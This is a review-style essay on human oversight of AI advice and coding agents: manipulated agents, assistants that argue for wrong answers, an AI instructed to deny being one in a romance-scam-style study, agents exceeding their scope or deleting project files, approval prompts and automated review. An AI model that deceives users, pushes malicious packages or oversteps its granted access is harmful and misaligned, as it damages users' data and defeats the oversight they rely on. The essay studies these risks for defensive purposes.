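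Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge what the agent produces, but assume it has worked honestly. A programmer might check whether the suggested code is well written without asking where the agent found the package.

The numbers are too small to establish that professionals were less likely to notice than other people. The percentages would fit none of 22 professionals and three of 37 other people noticing. If both groups had been equally likely to notice, all three would still have come from the larger group about a quarter of the time. Across all nine tasks, professionals noticed 44 of 357 manipulations (12.3 per cent) and other people noticed 84 of 552 (15.2 per cent), a difference that could also easily be chance. The researchers gave the programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so even the non-professionals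 were not beginners.

A safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not visibly protect people. That is still worrying for companies that expect their programmers to catch an agent's mistakes.

### From "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

Li and colleagues suggest that delegating a task changes the question people ask. People have reason to wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but once they have given an agent a job, they tend to ask whether the work is finished.

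Their participants' comments fit this description. One said they had missed the warnings because "I was more focused on solving problems". Another checked the first few results and trusted the rest once those looked right. A third trusted the AI's logic and looked only for simple syntax errors in the code.

The same idea would explain why Lit's participants trusted a chatbot whose directions worked, since working directions show that the task is getting done. Suppose a program won't start, and an agent fixes it by installing a package that also copies the owner's passwords. The owner can see that the program now starts and has no obvious reason to ask whether the fix was safe.

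Neither team tested this explanation directly. To do so, researchers would need to show some people a recommendation from an agent they had given a task and others the same recommendation in an unexpected message, then compare how often each group objected.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People who miss one piece of bad advice might still learn to distrust an assistant that keeps giving it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

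The assistant argued for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer each time with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer, and whether learning the correct answer after each earlier conversation affected this.

| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Switched after an assistant that had always been right | Switched after one that had always been wrong |
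|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance. In the last two rows, nearly half of the people without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been confident in because an assistant that had been wrong four times argued against it.

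People usually get no feedback on whether security advice was good. A badly protected laptop works normally, so its owner may never learn that the advice was bad.

Participants noticed some signs that an assistant was unreliable. Without feedback, people in the first of these experiments correctly judged that the always-right assistant had been wrong less often than the always-wrong one, but they then followed both equally often. With feedback, people who were unsure of their own answer rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent switched to its final answer. Lit's participants also followed advice from a source they did not much trust.

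People were better at telling true advice from false when they were surer of their own answer beforehand. Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90 per cent confident, an assistant arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. At 50 per cent confidence, the gap was about one point. Someone who has to ask how to set up a firewall is probably closer to 50 per cent. People who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

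The assistant was also more persuasive when it could argue. In one experiment, a one-line hint persuaded 17 per cent of people, while a conversation giving the same answer persuaded 42 per cent. Explanations don't help users judge advice if the users can't evaluate them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI's correct predictions than on its incorrect ones. When the AI added explanations, people relied on it more, but much of the increase was on incorrect predictions.

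Jones's participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have given in more easily than they would if their own bank account were at risk. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked an AI for advice less often and were more willing to admit they did not know. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), when the stakes were higher, people tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong.

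### A request to install an app

All of these people knew or could guess that they were dealing with software. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an AI passes as a person. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One partner was an AI instructed to deny being one. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had based on romance scams.

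On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 per cent) agreed when the AI asked, and about four (18 per cent) agreed when the human did. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one described as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, each for a different reason, so some people may have wanted one app more than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers may be more persuasive. Since the app was harmless, installing it was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment still shows that a friendly AI can get people to install software without mentioning a threat, as criminals do with fake checks that ask people to prove they are human.

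### Noticing, refusing and deadlines

Li and colleagues recorded whether people noticed a manipulation but not how they responded. They write that over 92 per cent of the attacks in a medical task "still got through", but they are assuming that everyone who noticed rejected the result and everyone else accepted it. Lit's participants show that people who notice do not always reject the result. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a better design, in which people see 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of them manipulative. The researchers count how often people flag a message and, separately, how often they choose the option it favours.

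The 18 ordinary messages also matter because they can show whether people become suspicious when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues manipulated every task, so their study cannot measure how well people tell manipulated tasks from ordinary ones, and the alerts may only have made people warier. Every alert in the study was also correct, whereas some would be false in everyday use.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails, some with the help of an AI's verdicts. The AI was right about every email in the set, so the experiment could not show whether the analysts would have noticed a mistake.

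None of the main experiments put people under a deadline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people using AI advice in pathology, the study of disease in tissue. Their average score on a measure of how far they moved towards the AI's judgement rose modestly, from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The average doesn't show whether people gave more weight to the AI's mistakes or to its correct advice.

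A brief search found no security experiment in which an AI adviser gave people facing a deadline both good and bad advice. It is therefore unknown whether having only an hour to act would make people worse at recognising an assistant's bad advice, or would just make them follow more of its advice, good and bad alike.

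## What do people check before they approve an agent's command?

An AI agent can carry out its own advice, so a user who asks one to secure a laptop may never type a command or open a settings menu. The user's main job is then to answer approval prompts, which ask for permission before the agent acts. Most of the evidence about these prompts comes from programmers, who use agents more than most people do. Many of them say they often approve actions without looking closely, even when they carefully read the code the agent writes.

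### How an agent asks

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A user gives the agent a task. The agent's language model writes an action, such as a command to install a package, and passes it to the harness, the program that carries out the model's actions on the user's computer. The harness checks the action against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt. After running an action, the harness returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session.

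Some harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex, its programming agent, may need the user's approval to do something outside the sandbox. The user can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session.

Most approval prompts don't mention a threat, so they are not urgent security instructions. But an agent asked to fix a security fault may need the user's permission to install the patch, and the user may see only a command and a few buttons.

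### Short commands with hidden effects

Zhong and colleagues discuss the command "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever is in the file setup.py. That file could have anywhere from three lines to three thousand. To find out what they are approving, users have to read the file and any other programs it starts.

Another example is "cargo build", a routine command that turns Rust code into a program. It can also run scripts from packages other people wrote. A malicious package could use such a script to read the key a programmer uses to log in to other computers, and the prompt would still show only "cargo build".

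Long commands can be equally unhelpful. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a string of linked commands that many people could not read, although all they did was change that word. Codex also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files. A user who accepted to save time could have been approving later edits to other files.

### What programmers consider

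Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of the 107, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter focused on the command or title.

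| Type of request or situation | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only read, not change anything | More likely to approve | 98% |
| The access has clear limits | More likely to approve | 81% |
| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to approve | 69% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to approve | 67% |
| The agent wants sensitive data | Would never approve | 62% |
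| The agent wants full administrator rights | Would never approve | 56% |

Scope matters because a permission can cover more than the job requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

Users can often judge whether a request fits the task, because they know what they asked for. This check is less useful when the harmful action looks like part of the task. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when programmers asked how to add a package, the manipulated agent recommended a malicious one.

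Practitioners also consider whether they can undo an action. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the computer's C drive, asks "why do you want to delete this?" and prefers to do any justified deletion personally. They also rely on backups and on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Backups can restore a deleted file but can't make a leaked password secret again. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, but an agent with that access can still leak any password it reads.

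When time is short, people may skip these checks. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver some work, "I'm not going to read anything". They would test the result and release it if it worked. A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, which resembles the habituation researchers have measured with security warnings.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

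Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they respond when it asks permission to act. The two need separate checks because an action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code. For example, an agent might send the developer's passwords to someone else and then write a good program.

The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading sensitive files and using the internet. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

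These figures may overstate how careless developers are. The 61 per cent includes developers who often approve internet use without close review but examine every other request. For individual types of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues also point out that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk.

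Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have affected both their awareness of incidents and their approval habits.

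Learning about an incident is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who tend to tick many boxes in a survey would report both more incidents and more types of quick approval. Experienced users may also approve requests quickly because they plan to watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong. The comparison group had only 46 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines added or removed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or customer data, changing the settings of live systems, and running destructive commands.

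Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. But cautious people may be more likely both to read diffs and to question commands. The four links were modest, and the researchers found only two other clear results among 76 comparisons of review habits with types of approval. One was that people who consulted documentation let agents read secrets without close review more often, which is harder to explain. The survey recorded developers' own reports at one point in time, so it cannot show that reading diffs would make anyone more careful.

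Other developers rely on checking the work afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. These users rarely watched an agent work. Most gave it small tasks and reviewed the results, which can catch bad code but comes too late to stop a harmful command. But 57 per cent of the developers in Wu's survey said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The interviews took place a year before the survey, and developers who say they watch an agent may mean anything from a glance to constant attention.

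### A simulated day with an assistant

People who don't write software also have to approve agents' actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

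One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had allowed eight necessary actions in advance, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions carried out |
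|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| An AI model first, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

People who set their own rules let through the most unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. When asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions, 133 went ahead because a participant approved them at the prompt. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but doesn't prevent anything by itself.

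Some of these approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants had judged examples of actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule saw a prompt for an unrequested action that they had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these 56 prompts.

The group that decided everything approved about 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. If approving a necessary action counts as obeying a genuine instruction, d′ is about 1.8 and c is −0.66. On that measure, these participants told the two kinds of action apart much better than the students did in the pop-up experiments, but they were strongly inclined to approve.

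Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants had no real money or messages at risk. It is unclear why the group with rules approved more, because its members saw prompts only for actions they had not already allowed or forbidden. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

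### Reports of damaged and leaked files

To learn what goes wrong outside experiments, Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm. The rest describe either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

The researchers found that the user's review of actions contributed to 105 reports (36 per cent). In 80 (28 per cent), the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (11 per cent), the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action, so six reports must have involved both. The model's own mistakes contributed to more reports (168), as did failures of the harness (218).

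In one case, a user switched off an agent's protection against deletion so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Among the reports where the researchers could tell whether the owner recovered the data, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss.

Automatic approval appears in more than twice as many reports as uninformative prompts. Bad prompts may have contributed to some of those 80 reports too, since Zhong and colleagues write that people choose automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The counts therefore don't show that careless users are the larger problem. We also can't tell from public complaints how often prompts work, because someone who refuses a harmful command has no damaged files to report.

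### What the companies' records show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 of every 100 commands were safe. The comparison with plans shows that users sometimes say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is a less common reason to refuse a single command.

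Data from OpenAI suggest that few approval prompts need a refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the company's internal use with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 and refused seven. If its decisions were right, a person would have had to answer about 100 prompts for each one that needed a refusal.

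Many people turn off the prompts for some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". With such a rule, "python3 setup.py" would run without a prompt, whatever the file contained.

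People who have used agents longer give them more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic believes they have stopped approving each step and now intervene when something goes wrong. This can work when a mistake unfolds slowly, but a command can delete a folder before anyone can react.

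### Careless people or uninformative prompts?

The best evidence that people don't read prompts comes from a test by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so most contained enough information for a reviewer to recognise the danger.

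Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain part of this rise, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The result is so lopsided that it is hard to attribute entirely to the test environment. Still, the testers had no files of their own to lose there, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automatic check.

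Other evidence suggests that better information helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the full invoices. People cannot discover this from a prompt that shows only the recipient and the file name, however carefully they read it.

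In a small exploratory study, 80 volunteers approved or denied requests, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests and 92 per cent of the harmless ones. When the display also showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's actions, they approved 24 per cent of the harmful requests and 86 per cent of the harmless ones. By these figures, the fuller display made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77) and less inclined to approve requests overall (c moved from −0.75 to −0.19).

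Both explanations seem partly right. Many people don't read a prompt closely enough to notice a plain danger, and in some prompts the danger isn't clear even to people who read closely. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision also took longer with the fuller display, at about 33 seconds instead of 16 with the conventional prompt. At those speeds, answering all 720 prompts in OpenAI's example to find the seven actions worth refusing would take about three and a quarter hours with the conventional prompt and more than six and a half with the fuller display. Herley's argument about security advice applies here too, since skipping the prompts can be a sensible way to save time unless one of the seven actions would do serious damage.

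Companies have begun to show users fewer prompts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The simulated day gives little evidence that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Participants who saw ten prompts because a model had dealt with the rest approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, while those who saw all 18 approved 40 per cent.

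## When is it safer to act at once, and when to check first?

The shop owner with an hour to install a patch can install it, ignore the email or spend part of the hour checking it. The best choice depends on how likely the email is to be genuine, how much the owner would lose from each mistake and how soon an attack might come. Rough guesses at these numbers are often enough, because the average losses from the three choices can differ by a factor of ten or more.

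### Three choices and their expected losses

Let p be the chance that the instruction is genuine, meaning that the threat is real and the remedy works. The owner loses L if a real threat strikes, H if they obey a false instruction, and c if they check. (H is an amount of harm here, but was a share of instructions in the formulas for discrimination.) Attackers strike at an hourly rate of h. A check takes t hours, and a share m of false instructions pass it.

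The expected loss from each choice is its average cost over many similar cases:

- act at once: (1 − p)H
- ignore the instruction: pL
- check, and obey if it passes: c + p(1 − e^(−ht))L + (1 − p)mH

The formula for ignoring the instruction treats an eventual attack as certain. The formula for checking adds the burden of the check, the risk that a real attack comes before the check ends, and the risk that a false instruction passes. The term 1 − e^(−ht) is the chance of at least one attack in t hours. For now, the checking formula leaves out the chance that the check rejects a genuine instruction.

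In an invented case, a real attack would cost $5,000 and a false instruction $3,000. The chance of attack is about 1 per cent an hour (h = 0.01). A check takes one hour, costs $20 and misses 5 per cent of false instructions.

| Chance that the instruction is genuine | Act at once | Ignore | Check first | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,970 | $50 | $169 | Ignore |
| 20% | $2,400 | $1,000 | $150 | Check |
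| 90% | $300 | $4,500 | $80 | Check |
| 99% | $30 | $4,950 | $71 | Act |

With these numbers, checking first is best when p is between about 3.3 and 97.6 per cent. The range is wide because an hour's check does little harm compared with either mistake. If the check took a day, the chance of an attack in the meantime would be 21 per cent, and acting at once would be best for any p above 72 per cent.

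A short deadline is not enough to justify acting at once on a message that is probably false. Suppose p is 20 per cent and an attack really would come within the hour. On average, checking would then cost $1,140 and ignoring the message $1,000, but acting at once would still cost $2,400. Acting is better than ignoring only if p is greater than H/(H + L), which is 37.5 per cent here, so a deadline can justify obeying without checking only when p is above that figure.

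Passing one check may not be enough. If p starts at 20 per cent and the instruction passes, p rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83 per cent. That is still in the range where checking is best, so the owner should check again in a different way. A second pass would raise p to 99 per cent, but only if the two checks are independent. Phoning the number in the email and visiting the website in the email are not independent checks, because the same criminal may control both.

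### Checks that reject genuine instructions

Real checks also make the opposite mistake. If a check wrongly rejects a share r of genuine instructions, and the owner then ignores them, the expected loss from checking becomes:

c + p[1 − (1 − r)e^(−ht)]L + (1 − p)mH

If r is 10 per cent, checking an instruction that is 99 per cent likely to be genuine costs $561 instead of $71, and acting at once becomes the best choice whenever p is above 83 per cent. An unreliable check therefore adds the most cost when the instruction is probably genuine.

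Winokur and colleagues' email experiment gives realistic error rates for a check by eye, with r at 11.2 per cent and m at 25.3 per cent. At those rates, checking is best only when p is between 15 and 78 per cent, and it costs $748 on average when p is 20 per cent. Reading the message carefully is still better than guessing, but looking up the software company's own announcement may be much more reliable.

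### How many faults do attackers use?

An expected attack usually never comes. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tracked vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 to see which ones attackers had used by late October 2026. One group of software makers belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

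| Maker of the software | Vulnerabilities exploited | Share of these already exploited when published | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | 2.4% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 1.4% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 1.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 1.5% | 41% | 17 |

Mosk attributes the long delay for Chinese products to slower detection of attacks, so the delay doesn't show that their users have more time. The security company Rapid7 gives an even lower rate for serious vulnerabilities in 2025, about 0.8 per cent.

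If attackers use only 2 per cent of genuine faults, ignoring an instruction with a p of 20 per cent costs $20 on average, no more than the check alone. This is Herley's case for ignoring routine advice. But companies tend to send urgent notices about faults that attackers are using or soon will, so 2 per cent is too low for those. Knowing whether anyone has confirmed attacks helps an owner more than knowing how severe the fault sounds.

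### How soon do attacks begin?

Criminals exploit few faults, but they often start soon after a fault is disclosed. For 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days, according to Rapid7 figures reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). If 71 per cent of attacks begin within a week and the hourly rate is constant, h is about 0.007, close to the 0.01 in the invented case.

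But Rapid7's figures are for the first known attack on anyone. Most individual shops and laptops face a much lower rate of attack, at least at first, so the invented case exaggerates the danger of taking an hour to check.

The same caution applies to negative average times to exploit, which mean that the first attacks came before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites another dataset with a median of zero for 2025. Both datasets cover only vulnerabilities that attackers used, so they can't show that a typical vulnerability is dangerous from the first day.

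Recorded exploitation dates are also less exact than they look. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,756 vulnerabilities that had such a date. For about two-thirds, the date was the day a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed them, and 1,041 dates fell on days when somebody added a large batch. In an early version of their data, 40 per cent of the dates recorded when somebody published an exploit, not when anyone used it.

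If nobody has attacked an owner yet, the danger may grow just as the genuine notice arrives. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a vulnerability could increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. In the news report *Google*, Greig (2026) says that one group of attackers exploited a fault in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. The model's constant h is therefore a simplification. In a case like this, an hour's delay is safer on the first day than a week later.

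Many organisations take far longer to patch than any check requires. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. An hour spent checking would add about 0.05 per cent to that time.

### What AI has changed

Attackers can find the fault that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. This used to take a skilled person a long time. Laurente-Ticong (November 2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI system designed to do it.

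Attackers may not have to wait for a vulnerability to be announced. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with public fixes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 97.1 per cent of cases, programmers had added the fix to the code before the announcement, with a median gap of 18 days. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a fault from a rough description before a patch was available.

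The clearest example of AI speeding up an attack is a campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in under four hours. Once the automated campaign was running, AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in all. PaperCut had released emergency patches in late August, before the attacker started work on August 31, so organisations that spent an hour checking the notice and then installed the patch would have been safe, while those that waited until the following week may not have been.

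It is less clear how much AI has increased attacks overall. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025. But Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says the surge in AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities has not led to a similar surge in exploitation, and only 8 per cent of the threat reports his company tracked described attackers using AI. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities after they got Mythos, but the number that attackers exploited did not clearly change. His data rule out a doubling in exploited vulnerabilities, but not a moderate rise.

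AI also can't explain most of the fall in the average time to exploit, which had dropped below zero by 2024, before AI agents were common. *Certifying Ghosts* acknowledges that its data do not show that AI caused the change.

Early reports of an attack can conflict, which makes h hard to estimate when it matters most. In October 2026, criminals exploited faults in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to four days before the patches and says mass activity began shortly after them. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, date the first attempts to 12 hours before the patches. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* contradicts Arghire on the scale of the attacks. All three reports describe a real threat, which was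 enough reason for anyone who ran a PHP website to install the official patch at once.

### Genuine updates that do harm

A genuine update can still break a computer. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting business computers from attack. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the program expected 20. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

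CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had affected 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the update really was from CrowdStrike. Most customers had no chance to check anything, since Falcon installed such updates automatically.

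CrowdStrike then warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion by distributing malware in a file called "crowdstrike-hotfix.zip". For some days, its customers needed to carry out a genuine urgent repair and reject false ones that looked much like it.

To include faulty updates in the model, let f be the chance that a genuine update fails badly, at a cost of another $3,000. Acting at once on an instruction that is 99 per cent likely to be genuine then costs $30 + $2,970f. If we assume that complaints from other users would always reveal the fault within an hour, waiting an hour is better only if f is above 1.4 per cent, or about one update in 73. We can't estimate the real rate from one famous failure, but failures as bad as CrowdStrike's are surely much rarer than that. Fear of a faulty update is therefore a weak reason for an ordinary owner to delay an urgent patch.

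### Waiting a few days for new packages

Programmers face a different problem with the packages they build into their programs. Criminals sometimes take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, which other people's computers may install automatically.

On March 31, 2026, somebody used a stolen access token to publish two malicious versions of Axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week. According to *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, these versions contacted the criminals within two seconds of installation. They were available for about four hours, or three according to an estimate quoted by ReversingLabs. Anyone who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them.

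Software can enforce such a wait, which programmers call a cooldown. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reviewed recent attacks of this kind on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and found that a one-day wait would have prevented harm in every case. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) recommends a week because some malicious versions stay available for several days. Several package tools added a cooldown setting in late 2025. GitHub has announced that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default (quoted in Willison, 2026).

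Waiting works here because a routine new version usually fixes nothing urgent, so the programmer loses almost nothing by waiting (L is close to zero), and m falls as security companies examine it. With an urgent patch, the same wait could be a serious mistake. In the invented case, the chance of an attack within three days is 51 per cent. Waiting that long to install a patch that is 99 per cent likely to be genuine would cost about $2,540 on average, compared with $30 for installing it at once. Some tools therefore let programmers exempt packages they trust, and Dependabot's default wait applies to ordinary version updates.

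Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown assumes somebody else will notice the problem. If everyone waited a week and nobody looked, the malicious version would do its damage a week later. But security companies can scan a package without waiting for victims, which partly answers the objection. Sonatype sells an alternative to cooldowns, but accepts a short wait as a fallback.

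A well-hidden attack can go undetected for longer than a cooldown lasts. In early 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program for compressing files, was public for about five weeks before the engineer Andres Freund noticed it. Datadog adds that a cooldown does not protect against accidental faults in packages that have been available for years.

### Making mistakes cheaper

An owner can also lower H before any message arrives by keeping a recent backup where malware can't reach it. Suppose $2,000 of the $3,000 is the cost of lost files and repairs, and the other $1,000 comes from stolen passwords. The backup might cut the first part to $200 but wouldn't change the second, so H would fall to $1,200. If a check takes a day, acting at once then becomes the best choice when p is above 51 per cent, rather than 72.

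Organisations can try a patch on a test machine that holds no real passwords or customer data and has no connection to the main network. This works well for catching an update like CrowdStrike's, which made computers crash immediately, but less well for catching malware, which can run unnoticed or do nothing for days.

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of computers and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers that crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon late, but that setting did not cover the kind of update that failed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over them. But a staged release leaves the last group of computers unprotected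 for longer, so a company fixing a flaw that attackers are already using has to move through the stages quickly.

Another option is to lower h during the check. PaperCut urged customers to block access to their PaperCut servers from the public internet. An administrator who wasn't sure about the patch could do this at once, since blocking access installs nothing and is easy to reverse. A home user who sees an alarming message can disconnect the computer from the internet and use a phone to look for the company's announcement. Disconnecting may stop an attack if the message is true, and does little harm if it is false.

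### A home user, a hospital and a power company

Home users can often check with very little effort. If a message says that a browser needs an urgent update, they can close the message and look for the update in the browser's own settings. Suppose this takes two minutes, costs $1 and misses only 1 per cent of false instructions. With the other numbers unchanged, acting straight from the message would be better only for someone more than 99.9 per cent sure it was genuine. Most home computers are also behind a router that blocks uninvited connections, which lowers h for many faults, though not for those that a malicious web page can exploit.

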